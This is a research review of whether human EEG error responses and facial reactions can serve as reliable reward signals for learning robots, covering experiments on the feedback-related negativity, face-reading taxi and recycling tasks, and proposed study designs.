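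As a further precaution, the weight on the human-derived reward started at 3 and shrank with practice, to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. By then the program was learning almost entirely from whether it won or lost, so mistakes in the brain signal could have little effect on what it learned. A kitchen robot could phase out the signal in the same way only if it had another measure of success, and it would have none if it needed the signal to find out what the person wants.

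## Whether the brain's error response marks bad outcomes or unexpected ones

Suppose the kitchen robot has always left wet glasses on the draining board, and one evening it dries them and puts them away. Its owner is surprised and delighted. If the brain response that engineers use as an error signal marks anything unexpected, a decoder will flag a probable mistake, and the robot will learn to leave the glasses wet. If the response marks only outcomes that are worse than expected, the robot will keep drying the glasses and putting them away. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about which is true.

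Most of the evidence concerns the feedback-related negativity (FRN), a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp about a quarter of a second after someone learns how a choice turned out. Error-related potentials take this form when a person learns of an error from an outside source, as when watching a robot. In a typical experiment, people choose between symbols on a screen and then see whether they have won money. The voltage is usually lower after bad outcomes than after good ones. Sambrook and Goslin note in *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* that "negativity" refers only to this difference. It could arise because bad outcomes lower the voltage or because good ones raise it.

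### Three accounts of the response

In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the FRN carries a signed prediction error. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire faster when an outcome is better than expected and slower when it is worse. Their signal reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, where dopamine inhibits certain cells. A worse-than-expected outcome reduces the dopamine, so those cells become more active and produce a negative voltage on the scalp. If this is right, a robot could use the FRN much as a learning program uses a reward.

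Other researchers think the response marks any unexpected outcome, good or bad. *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error* (Huang and Yu, 2014) describes an experiment in which people judged whether their answer was right before they learned the truth. A feedback-related negativity appeared both when they unexpectedly turned out to be wrong and when they unexpectedly turned out to be right.

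A newer interpretation attributes most of the effect to good outcomes. *Action or Stimulus* (Albrecht, Ghio and Bellebaum, 2026) summarises work that statistically separated the signal into a negative part, which was the same for rewards and non-rewards, and a positive part that occurred only for rewards. The positive part, called the reward positivity, cancels some of the dip after a reward, so the signal after a non-reward looks more negative by comparison. An ordinary correct action that isn't rewarding would also lack the positivity, so a decoder might confuse it with a mistake.

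### The shock that fails to come

Experiments in which people only win money or fail to win it cannot separate these accounts very well, because failing to win is a worse outcome than winning and also means receiving less. Painful shocks separate being worse from receiving less. If a person expects a shock and none comes, the outcome is unexpected and less than they expected, but good.

The table compares an unexpected omission with an equally unexpected delivery under each account.

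| What the FRN follows | Omitted money | Omitted shock |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse than expected | More negative | Less negative |
| Surprise of any kind | No difference | No difference |
| More or less than expected | More negative | More negative |

The reward positivity reading makes the same predictions as the better-or-worse account if relief counts as a reward. Researchers often use "salience prediction error" for both surprise of any kind and the more-or-less signal. This is confusing because the two differ on every omission in the table.

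Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) ran this test in *The feedback-related negativity signals salience prediction errors, not reward prediction errors*. The voltage was more negative when a shock was omitted than when it was delivered, and the same was true for money. The brain therefore responded similarly to avoiding a shock and to missing out on money, which is hard to reconcile with Holroyd and Coles's account. Surprise alone does not explain the result either, since an unexpected shock should surprise people as much as the unexpected omission of one.

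Shocks and money differ in more than value, so Huang and Yu used money for both gains and losses. Fifteen people saw a pie chart showing a 30 or 70 per cent chance of winning, or of losing, and then saw the outcome. The voltage was more negative when nothing was won or lost (0.32 microvolts on average) than when something was (2.07). This gap was larger for losses (2.42 microvolts) than for wins (1.08), even though avoiding a loss is a good outcome. Rare outcomes also produced more negative voltages (0.57 microvolts) than common ones (1.82).

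Huang and Yu conclude that the feedback-related negativity (FRN) marks outcomes that are less than expected, but their results only partly fit that conclusion. A response to "less than expected" should be strongest when an omission is rare, and a rare delivery should make the voltage more positive, because it is more than expected. Instead, rarity made the response more negative for both omissions and deliveries, with no reliable interaction between rarity and outcome. This looks more like two separate effects, one of omission and one of surprise.

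A larger experiment supports this suspicion. Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, analysed data from 51 students who had to press a button quickly when a white square appeared. Depending on the trial, a fast press won points, prevented a loss or had no effect on the score. The software kept adjusting the time limit so that the students succeeded about 66 per cent of the time. When points could be won, failure produced a voltage 0.70 microvolts more negative than success did. When points could be lost, success produced the more negative voltage, by 1.01 microvolts.

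The voltage was lower whenever the score stayed the same, including after an avoided loss. Avoiding a loss was both good and common in this game, so the result goes against both the idea that the FRN marks bad outcomes and the idea that it marks unexpected ones. When nothing was at stake, the score never changed, and the voltage did not differ between success and failure, even though failures were rarer. Rawls and colleagues suggest that all consequential outcomes, both gains and losses, suppress the FRN, and larger stakes did suppress it more.

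The same recordings contained a second signal, frontal midline theta, which is rhythmic activity at 4 to 8 cycles per second over the same part of the scalp. Theta was stronger after failure than after success both when people could win points and when nothing was at stake, which suggests that it follows surprise more than reward. But when people were trying to avoid a loss, theta did not differ between failure and success, although failures were just as rare. Rawls and colleagues think theta acts as a general alarm, which the threat of loss has already set off before the outcome appears. A decoder that used both theta and the FRN would combine signals that respond to different things, neither of which consistently separated good outcomes from bad.

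Holroyd's side can answer that researchers in the shock experiments looked for the response too early. Rawls and colleagues report that Heydari and Holroyd found what looked like a reward positivity for avoided shocks, but later than usual, when another brain response normally occurs. Rawls and colleagues reply that the delay might occur because a shock arrives at once, whereas money arrives after the experiment. Their own game used points throughout, and the reversal still appeared at the usual time.

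Brain scans have not settled the argument. *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which locates changes in blood oxygen but tracks them too slowly, over seconds, to isolate a response as brief as the FRN. Thirty people were shown a 25 or 75 per cent chance of receiving a ten-yuan note or a painful shock to the hand, and pressed a button to predict whether it would come. The researchers coded each unexpected delivery as +1 and each unexpected omission as −1, for both money and shocks. Activity matched this code in the fusiform gyrus (a visual area), the right middle frontal gyrus and part of the left cingulate gyrus. No region matched a reward code, in which the signs for shocks would be reversed.

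Asking people for their predictions was better than assuming that they believed the pie chart. But the code separates deliveries from omissions and has little to do with surprise, because both kinds of outcome were unexpected. Also, a solid blue disc announced deliveries and a solid grey one announced omissions, and a visual area might well respond more to blue than to grey. Gu and colleagues found no such signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, where many researchers locate the source of the FRN. Activity there was higher for expected outcomes than for unexpected ones.

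### Evidence that the sign matters

The omission experiments did not test outcomes that always arrive and differ only in whether they are good or bad news. Stewardson and Sambrook (2021) did so in *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli*. They calibrated a small, a medium and a large shock for each of 49 students, of whom 44 completed the experiment. Before each choice, a cue indicated that the shock would be either small or medium, or either medium or large. The medium shock was bad news after the first kind of cue and good news after the second, though its strength and its probability of one half were the same in both cases.

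The voltage was clearly more negative when the medium shock was worse than the alternative than when it was better. Neither surprise nor the delivery of a shock can explain this difference. A signal that tracked whether the shock was stronger or weaker than expected would have produced the opposite pattern, because the bad shock was stronger than expected. This seems the cleanest evidence that the brain response can distinguish outcomes that are worse than expected from those that are better. The difference came earlier and ended sooner than a normal FRN, which Stewardson and Sambrook take as a hint that the FRN includes more than a dopamine signal.

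Sambrook and Goslin had earlier reviewed the literature to see whether the response reflects a signed prediction error. A signed error should raise the voltage for a better outcome and lower it for a worse one, with larger errors causing larger shifts. An unsigned error should move the voltage in the same direction in both cases. Among the reviewed studies that varied the probability of a reward, 13 found the signed pattern and 6 found no effect. Among those that varied the size of the reward, 6 found the signed pattern, 8 found no effect and 3 found the reverse.

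Much of that disagreement could have come from measurement, since some teams measured the FRN in time windows that did not overlap. Sambrook and Goslin therefore ignored the published statistics, traced the printed voltage curves from 55 datasets point by point, and averaged them. On this common measure, both the likelihood and the size of a reward affected the FRN as a signed error should. Unsigned effects were also strong across much of the recording. However, only two of the studies included trials where the best possible outcome was avoiding a loss, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about omitted punishments.

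The findings may conflict partly because some participants were trying to learn and others were not. Stewardson and Sambrook note that the FRN is weak or absent in people who only watch outcomes. Huang and Yu's participants just confirmed what they had seen, whereas the students receiving shocks were trying to work out which choice hurt less. But the students in Rawls and colleagues' game were acting too, so passivity cannot fully explain the conflict.

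### Bad news and surprise at different moments

*Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2021) separated bad outcomes from unexpected ones within single trials. Forty people tried to press a button after a set interval that they had to discover. After each press, they marked on a scale how early or late they thought they had been and reported how confident they were. They then saw how early or late they had actually been, marked on the same scale.

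Someone who expects to miss by 20 centimetres to the left and misses by 20 to the right has done exactly as badly as they expected, but has good reason to be surprised. For every press, the researchers calculated how the size of the mistake compared with the person's prediction, and how far the actual position was from the predicted one. The FRN grew when the result was worse than the person had predicted. Neither the distance between the predicted and actual positions nor the size of the mistake itself reliably affected it. The distance from the predicted position did affect the P3a, a positive response at about 330 to 430 milliseconds, which was also larger when people had been confident.

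This suggests that the brain registers that an outcome is worse than expected slightly before it registers that the outcome is unexpected. A decoder that reads a second or two of EEG picks up both signals. The result also implies that when a person has already noticed a mistake, seeing its consequences produces little further FRN.

The FRN may only appear to be signed. Hoy and colleagues used a similar timing game that varied whether outcomes were good, how large they were and how likely. They found that the apparent signed effect came from two overlapping unsigned responses: a frontal theta response that grew with the size of a loss, and a slower response towards the back of the head that grew with the size of a win. These could be nearly as useful to a decoder as a true signed signal, since they differ in location and frequency. But the decoder would have to learn to tell them apart, and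 training on recordings without pleasant surprises would not teach it to do so.

### What error decoders respond to

The experiments described so far compared averages. Zubarev and Parkkonen (2018), in *Evidence for a general performance-monitoring system in the human brain*, examined what else a decoder recognises after it learns to recognise one kind of error, which is closer to what an engineer would ask. They recorded 14 people with EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

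Participants chose between unfamiliar letters by looking at them, and a computer worked out from their brain signals which one they had picked. Each letter had a fixed chance of earning a point, from 20 to 80 per cent. The computer sometimes reported the wrong letter, partly because the researchers made it do so on 15 per cent of trials. Later, the participants made the same choices by quickly lifting a finger, and sometimes lifted the wrong one.

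The researchers trained decoders to recognise four contrasts: wrong and right finger movements, wrong and right readings by the computer, bad and good feedback, and surprising and unsurprising bad feedback. They balanced the trials in the third contrast so that bad and good feedback were equally surprising. Then they tested whether a decoder trained on one contrast worked on another. The area under the curve peaked at 0.558 between finger errors and surprising bad feedback, reliably above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It peaked at 0.540 between finger errors and bad feedback in general, which was not reliably above 0.5. Computer errors showed the same pattern, at 0.554 and 0.540.

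Zubarev and Parkkonen conclude that the shared brain activity reflects violated expectations rather than reward. If they are right, a decoder trained on a machine's mistakes partly detects surprise. But their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the two scores are close together and they tested each against chance, not against the other. They also acknowledge that a failure to transfer does not prove that the brain sources differ.

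The surprising feedback was also more disappointing. Getting nothing after picking the 80 per cent letter gives a signed prediction error of −0.8, compared with −0.2 after picking the 20 per cent letter. A decoder that recognised disappointment would therefore have passed the surprise test too. The evidence that the decoder was not recognising disappointment is that it failed to transfer to bad feedback in general, where a signed signal should have shown up clearly.

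The response to an outcome can also depend on what the person thinks caused it. Albrecht and colleagues had 43 people learn from small wins and losses in a deliberately ambiguous task, in which one button and one symbol each paid off 65 per cent of the time. They told some participants that the button mattered and others that the symbol did. They then checked what each person had come to believe by offering choices in which the better button and the better symbol conflicted.

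When feedback came after one second, losses produced a more negative response than wins, whether people credited their own action or the symbol. When it came after seven seconds, the difference remained only in people who credited their own action. The wins and losses were the same for everyone, so a decoder could classify one person's reaction correctly and miss another's because they explained the outcome differently. The experiment did not include a third party to blame, such as a robot, but an owner who thinks they gave a bad instruction may respond to a broken glass differently from one who thinks the robot was careless.

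### Training data in which every error is rare and bad

The training data for a decoder usually can't be used to separate unwanted outcomes from unexpected ones, because the occasional mistakes in a calibration session are both. If the data did separate them, engineers could train the decoder without settling what the FRN means.

A simple model shows why this is a problem. Let the brain response be

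x = a·U + b·H + noise

where U is 1 if the action was unexpected, H is 1 if it was unwanted, and both are otherwise 0. In the calibration session U and H are always equal. Errors then produce an average response of a + b and correct actions produce 0, so the recordings reveal only the sum. A person whose brain responds purely to surprise (a = 2, b = 0) and one whose brain responds purely to harm (a = 0, b = 2) would give identical data, and the decoders would be equally accurate.

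The surprise decoder would flag the robot for drying the glasses but not for putting the mug in the wrong cupboard every evening, because the owner has come to expect that. The harm decoder would flag the mug and ignore the glasses. A reward of 1 − p based on the surprise decoder would discourage helpful new behaviour and gradually stop discouraging repeated mistakes.

Recording more sessions of the same kind or using a better classifier does not separate surprise from harm. If the two affect different parts of the signal, as Frömer and colleagues' results suggest, the classifier will use both parts, because both predict the label. Discarding correct actions afterwards until the classes are the same size does not help either, because the person still expected the robot to succeed during the recording.

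### An experiment with frequent errors and rare improvements

Researchers could separate surprise from harm by making the robot fail most of the time. Sallet, Camille and Procyk (2013) came close to this design in *Modulation of feedback-related negativity during trial-and-error exploration*. Twelve men searched by trial and error for the correct disc among five. Their first choice had a 20 per cent chance of being right, so early errors were common, and the chance rose as they eliminated discs. The feedback-related negativity (FRN) grew with the size of the prediction error for both right and wrong answers. On the fourth choice, when the odds were even, the responses to right and wrong answers did not reliably differ.

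That looks like a response to surprise, but an error in this game was hardly bad, since no money was at stake and a player who got the fourth choice wrong then knew exactly where the correct disc was. With only twelve people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. A blue ellipse that signalled the men to start a new search produced a similar response, regardless of how likely the ellipse was to appear. Sallet and colleagues suggest that the FRN may mark any event that calls for a change of behaviour.

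A version for robots would need outcomes that people care about. Suppose a participant chooses where each glass should go and earns money for every glass the robot puts there. In one block the robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and in the other it fails 80 per cent of the time. The participant knows which block they are in. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the prediction errors are as follows.

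| Block | Outcome | Probability | Signed error | Unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot usually succeeds | Success | 80% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Robot usually succeeds | Failure | 20% | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Robot usually fails | Success | 20% | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Robot usually fails | Failure | 80% | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The researchers would train a decoder on the block where the robot usually succeeds and test it on the one where the robot usually fails. A decoder that had learned the signed error would still give failures higher error scores than successes. One that had learned surprise would give the rarer successes higher scores, and its area under the curve would fall below 0.5.

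A decoder that had learned to respond to both surprise and value would fall in between, and the two blocks would show how much it responded to each. Suppose its error score is a·|δ| − b·δ, where δ is the signed prediction error. The average score for failures minus the average score for successes is then 0.6a + b in the first block and b − 0.6a in the second. Differences of 2.2 and −0.2, for example, would mean that a = 2 and b = 1, so surprise would have twice the weight of value.

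The test should compare rankings rather than count flags. Even a perfect signed decoder might use a threshold of −0.3, halfway between the two outcomes in the first block. The decoder would then flag none of the failures in the second block, which score −0.2. Whichever theory is right, a person who has grown used to a bad robot gives a weaker signal about its mistakes.

The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. Participants should state their prediction before some of the actions, as they did for Gu and colleagues, because people who know the odds may still not expect the likelier outcome. The same movement should count as a success on some trials and a failure on others, so that the decoder cannot learn to recognize the movement instead of the outcome. On some trials, success should require the arm to stay still, since the omission experiments suggest that the brain may treat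 "nothing happened" as a separate category. Adding a harmless rare event, such as a light coming on, would show how the decoder scores surprise when nobody gains or loses.

A block of 300 actions, at one every five seconds, would take 25 minutes and yield 60 rare outcomes. Stewardson and Sambrook cite work in which 20 trials per person were enough to measure an average FRN in a group of 25, though a decoder would probably need more. If the ranking did reverse, the same recordings could help repair the decoder. Training it on both blocks, with the rare successes labelled as correct, would penalise it for relying on surprise and push it to use whatever information about value the EEG contains.

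## Facial reactions as a training signal

EEG decoders have trouble distinguishing welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. A camera might do better, because people tend to smile at good news and frown at bad. It also needs no electrodes, so a household robot could watch its owner's face all day. The hard part is turning changing facial expressions into a number that a learning program can use.

### From emotion labels to rewards

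The simplest method is a fixed table of rewards. Software labels a face as happy or angry, and a programmer decides in advance that happy is worth, say, +1 and angry −1. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system by Broekens that added this number to the robot's ordinary reward and used nine stickers on the person's face to help recognise expressions. Arakawa and colleagues later used an existing emotion classifier in a similar way. The weakness is that nobody checks the table against the task. If people smile because the program is frustrating them, the program is rewarded for frustrating them.

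Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train a program to play a version of the video game Mario by pressing keys for good and bad moves. They told some visitors that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, but only the keypresses affected it, because reading faces in real time in a museum was too difficult. The visitors who thought their faces counted exaggerated their expressions, and a neural network could then predict their keypresses from their faces more accurately than those of the other visitors. In a later simulation, a program learned from the predicted keypresses alone. People can therefore teach with their faces when they try to, but expressions made in order to teach are explicit feedback.

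Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor used smiles more cautiously. According to Cui and colleagues, the three modelled how likely people were to smile while demonstrating a task, then steered a learning program towards situations where a smile was likely, which improved its exploration. If the task's own reward still determines which actions the program keeps, a misleading smile wastes some time but does not give the program a wrong goal.

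### Observers with money on a taxi

Cui and colleagues set out to learn from people whom nobody had asked to teach or react. They start from the standard description of a learning task: the possible situations S, the actions A, the probabilities T that an action leads from one situation to another, a reward function, a distribution of starting situations d₀ and a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. They then move the reward function into the observer's head and add the observer's reactions:

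⟨S, A, T, R_H, X_H, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

R_H is the observer's reward function, X_H is the set of reactions the machine could record, and Ξ is the reaction model. The machine has no access to R_H and must choose actions that score well on it using only the reactions. The definition includes the observer's beliefs and attention in the situation, though the experiments did not model either.

Nobody can write Ξ down for a real person, so Cui and colleagues train a network to infer the reward that probably caused a reaction. People first watch a task whose rewards the researchers know, which lets the researchers label every stretch of video of their faces. The trained network can then interpret faces during a task whose rewards the machine has not been given.

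The labels are correct only if the observers' preferences match the researchers' reward function, so Cui and colleagues gave the observers a financial stake in the outcome. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three episodes of a game in which a taxi drives around a grid. The taxi earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each observer started with 12 dollars in poker chips, paid 4 to lease a taxi for each episode, and gained or lost chips as the taxi earned or lost money. At the end they exchanged the chips for a gift card. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes".

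The taxi was designed to drive badly. At the start and after each pickup or collision, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step it had a 10 per cent chance of choosing again. Two of the three targets cost the observer money, so mistakes were common. This made the network less likely than a typical ErrP decoder to respond to rare events rather than bad ones.

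### From a face to a ranking

A program called OpenFace measured the observers' head positions and facial action units, which are small movements such as raising the inner eyebrow or pulling up the corner of the lips. The researchers also calculated how fast the head moved up and down or from side to side, so that the network could recognise nods and shakes. The network took a few seconds of these measurements and estimated the probability that the observer had just seen each of the three rewards. During training, it also predicted which gestures, such as pouts and eye-rolls, human annotators had marked. This extra task helped it learn from a small dataset.

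The network never saw the game, so it could not tell whether the taxi had hit a car or collected a passenger. A separate program did know, and combined the two kinds of information with Bayes' rule. If m is a possible assignment of the three rewards to the three objects, q is the object the taxi hit and x is the reaction, then

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network estimates from the observer's face a 60 per cent chance of +6, 25 per cent of −1 and 15 per cent of −5. Two of the six possible assignments give passengers the +6. If all six were equally likely beforehand, the probability that passengers are worth +6 rises from 33 to 60 per cent. Two more such reactions to later passenger pickups raise it to 92 per cent, so repetition can make up for an unreliable network, much as it can for an ErrP decoder.

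Before training the network, six of the researchers tried to rank the game's objects by reward themselves, by watching the observers' faces next to a version of the game with the objects disguised. Their score was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They averaged 0.21, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, when guessing would give 50. The best judge scored 0.57, or about 78 per cent, and was the only one reliably better than chance. The faces therefore contained useful information, but most of the six could not extract much of it.

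The network did reliably better than chance at the same ranking task on episodes it had not trained on. It tended to do badly with observers the human judges also found hard to read.

Smiles were among the most common gestures, but they were nearly useless as a signal because they did not follow passengers much more often than they followed collisions. Frowns were a better guide to bad events, and nods to good ones. No single gesture distinguished a $1 loss from a $5 loss, because the two produced similar reactions. Facial reactions seem to share this limitation with the ErrPs in the falling-blocks game, which did not show how sharply the cursor had swerved. Of the starting beliefs the researchers tried, the Bayesian program had the most trouble recovering from a strong belief that the two penalties were swapped.

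### Live learning and a second robot

The taxi then learned from ten new observers as they watched, updating its beliefs after their reactions and driving accordingly. Nine of the ten sessions earned more than a random policy, eight of them significantly more. In seven, the taxi ended up favouring an assignment that puts passengers first, which leads to the best driving. Guessing would put passengers first about a third of the time, so the chance of seven or more successes would be about 2 per cent.

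These sessions took place in the researchers' homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, with their friends as observers. The observers were unpaid and had no practice driving the taxi. Cui and colleagues think this probably made the results worse, which is plausible. Because the observers were unpaid, the results also suggest that people react to a score in a game even when they gain nothing from it. But friends may be more expressive than strangers, and ten short sessions are too few to show how often the method would fail.

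The last test used a real robot arm that put objects into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers watched it, earning 2 dollars for every can it recycled and losing 1 dollar for any other object. The network had been trained only on the taxi game. For each of eight robot movements, the researchers averaged the network's estimates of how positive the faces looked over the whole movement and across all observers. They then ranked the movements by these averages, and the rank correlation with the true ranking was τ = 0.70.

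That is a strong result for a network applied to a new task, but it depends on averaging reactions across observers. Averaging removes noise only if the observers all want the same thing, and here the payments ensured that they did. Two people who share a kitchen may disagree about where the glasses go, and the average of their reactions would then not reflect what either of them wants.

In every test, the researchers decided what counted as good. A more demanding experiment would pay half of the observers when the taxi hit roadblocks and check whether the taxi learned a different goal from each group. The early ErrP experiment came closer to this by having people secretly choose a target for a simulated robot. The observers in the taxi game also had nothing else to do, whereas the owner of a kitchen robot might be frowning at a recipe rather than at the robot.

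### Detecting a robot's mistakes

Most recent work has had the narrower aim of detecting a robot's mistakes so that it can stop and correct them. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that did this in real time. It handed people pipes for building a bench and then packed objects into boxes. The researchers programmed in some mistakes, such as putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. Software flagged a possible mistake when more than half of a four-second stretch of video looked like a reaction to one, or when the person said something like "you missed it". If the arm had moved within the last three seconds, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said nothing was wrong, the software became less sensitive to their face for a while.

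Fourteen people worked with this robot and fourteen with one that waited for complaints. On the bench task, the first robot detected mistakes after an average of 9.0 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for the second. Reactions triggered 38.5 per cent of the first robot's detections on the bench task and 53.8 per cent on the packing task. One participant had not planned to report a mistake, but did so when the robot asked.

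Stiber and colleagues report that the robot detected every mistake the participants noticed. Participants could also report mistakes unprompted, so this result does not show how well the robot read faces. The experiment also does not show that the robot needed to read faces, because the other robot never asked how things were going. A third robot that asked after randomly chosen movements might have done just as well. Still, asking is a sensible way to use an unreliable signal. The participants did not seem to mind false alarms, and some took the questions as a sign that the robot was paying attention.

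Results were much worse in conversation. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, recorded 40 people in 240 conversations with a robot that talked them through recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, so the researchers knew what each person thought. People reported mistakes in 27 per cent of exchanges.

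Their best model scored an area under the curve of 0.48 on video of the person, slightly worse than guessing. The same design scored 0.78 on short internet clips of people who looked obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion. Seventeen human raters watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56 per cent correctly, whereas calling every exchange free of mistakes would have scored 70 per cent. The raters' agreement with one another was no better than chance.

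Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have contributed, because someone about to report a mistake has less reason to frown at it. The mistakes also had no consequences, unlike those of a taxi that loses the observer's money. A household robot would make many such minor mistakes, and its owner's blank face would not mean approval.

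### How well faces track feelings

Psychologists disagree about how closely faces follow emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression. To be a good sign of an emotion, an expression must appear most of the time when people feel that emotion and seldom when they do not. In a meta-analysis cited in the paper, covering 76 studies and 4,487 people, the predicted expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average. The strength of the expression correlated at 0.31 with measures of the emotion. Most studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion.

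That missing figure matters for a robot learning from faces. Suppose people make a certain face 22 per cent of the time when they are pleased and 5 per cent of the time when they are not. If the robot starts from even odds, seeing the face raises the probability that they are pleased to 81 per cent, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 45 per cent. But if people also make the face 22 per cent of the time when they are not pleased, seeing it provides no information about whether they are pleased.

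Smiles seem to be an unreliable sign of happiness. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which both a frustrating task and a delightful one made people smile. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second gave a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is supposed to show real happiness. Smiling depended more on whether the winners were interacting with the audience than on how happy they said they were.

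This fits the view that expressions are mainly signals to other people. *The facial expression of surprise* similarly notes that the presence of others seems to draw out smiles as strongly as emotion does. If so, owners may show little expression to a robot they regard as an appliance, but may smile politely at one they regard as a guest, even when it puts the glasses in the wrong place.

Surprise is even less visible. *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) reports eight experiments in which something contradicted participants' expectations. Most participants said they were surprised and behaved accordingly, but only 4 to 25 per cent showed it on their faces, usually just by raising their eyebrows. Nobody showed the full expression, even when the event was made more surprising. Yet most participants believed they had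 looked very surprised. An owner might therefore think the robot has seen their surprise when their face has barely moved.

Researchers also dispute how strongly emotions and facial expressions are linked on average. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies and found an average effect size of only 0.13 in those that measured complete expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that the same data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both sides could be right, because an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be far too small for a robot to infer what one person felt at one moment.

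### Learning what a face means in context

A defender of the taxi experiment can reply that it does not need a universal code for emotions, because the network maps facial movements directly to rewards without classifying a scowl as anger or concentration. If people in a certain situation smile when they lose money, the network can learn that too. Barrett and colleagues themselves say that facial movements carry information and that their meaning depends on context.

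Some large studies support this reply. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of reactions from people in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. These dimensions came from patterns in the data, not from six standard faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, photographed actors used a variety of faces for most emotions, and people interpreted the photographs differently when they could read the scene the actor was responding to.

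The reply is good but applies only partly to Cui and colleagues' network, which they deliberately kept from seeing the task so that it would work on other tasks. The network therefore relies on facial expressions meaning much the same thing in each task. That assumption held well enough between the taxi and can tasks, when the same people watched both and had money at stake, but it could easily fail between a game and a kitchen task. A network that also saw what the robot was doing could learn that a scowl over the chopping board is normal, but it would need new training data for each activity.

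### Finding the event behind a reaction

To learn from a frown, a robot must know what caused it as well as what it means. In the taxi game, facial reactions were most likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. They could begin early because observers could see the taxi heading for a parked car. Frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event.

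If a reaction begins at time t, a robot can compare the possible causes with

P(event i | reaction) ∝ cᵢ · f(t − tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the time of event i, cᵢ is how likely that event is to provoke such a reaction, and f describes how delays vary. Suppose a person frowns half a second after the robot puts down a mug and a second and a half after it lifts a glass. If frowns are three times as likely to begin at the longer delay, and both events are equally provoking, there is a 75 per cent chance that the glass caused the frown. A robot that always blamed its latest action would blame the mug.

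Given the timings in the taxi game, a single reaction could belong to either of two events up to 6.4 seconds apart. This may be why Cui and colleagues failed to predict more detailed quantities from faces, such as how good each move was or how far it fell short of the best move. Two successive moves can have very different scores, but the observer's face looks almost the same during both. Passengers and collisions were easier to predict because several uneventful moves usually separated them. A household robot could create similar gaps by pausing after important actions, though it would then take longer to put the glasses away.

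Whether a reaction looks positive or negative can also change as it develops. When people on television get a pleasant surprise, viewers rate their faces as less positive in the first moments than a little later. A robot that judged its owner's face too soon might mistake a welcome surprise for an unwelcome one.

Stiber and colleagues' rule that the arm must have moved in the last three seconds is a crude form of attribution. It would stop the robot from responding to a person's reaction to a slammed door while the robot was idle, but not while it was moving. It also fails to cover mistakes that consist of doing nothing. One planned mistake was a seven-second pause with earbuds in the gripper, and a puzzled look in the last few seconds of that pause would not have counted.

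### Differences between people

Face-reading systems work much better on people whose faces were in their training data. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, showed people videos of robots and humans failing at things, such as a robot falling over while playing football, along with videos in which nothing went wrong. They recorded 25 usable sets of reactions with an ordinary camera and with cameras on a neckband that filmed the chin and cheeks from below. On people it had not seen, the best model was right about whether the video contained a failure 66 per cent of the time with the neckband and 61 per cent with the ordinary camera. About 58 per cent of the frames came from videos without a failure, so always answering "no failure" would have been right nearly as often as the model using the ordinary camera.

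Training on 5 per cent of a person's own data raised the figures to 85 and 79 per cent. This probably exaggerates the benefit of personal training. The researchers chose the 5 per cent at random, so the training and test data may have come from the same moments of video, as with the overlapping windows in the blood-flow study. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success at detecting repeated errors within individuals, but does not test its models on new people.

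The viewers in Parreira and colleagues' experiment also had no stake in the outcomes they watched. Many people would laugh at a robot falling over on a football pitch, but fewer would laugh if it fell on their own wine glasses. A model trained on recordings of the viewers' faces might learn to treat amusement as a sign of failure.

A new owner could calibrate a robot to their facial reactions by watching something like the taxi game for a few minutes with a little money at stake, since the rewards would be known. Researchers would still need to test whether the owner's face when they lose 5 dollars resembles their face when the robot chips a favourite mug.

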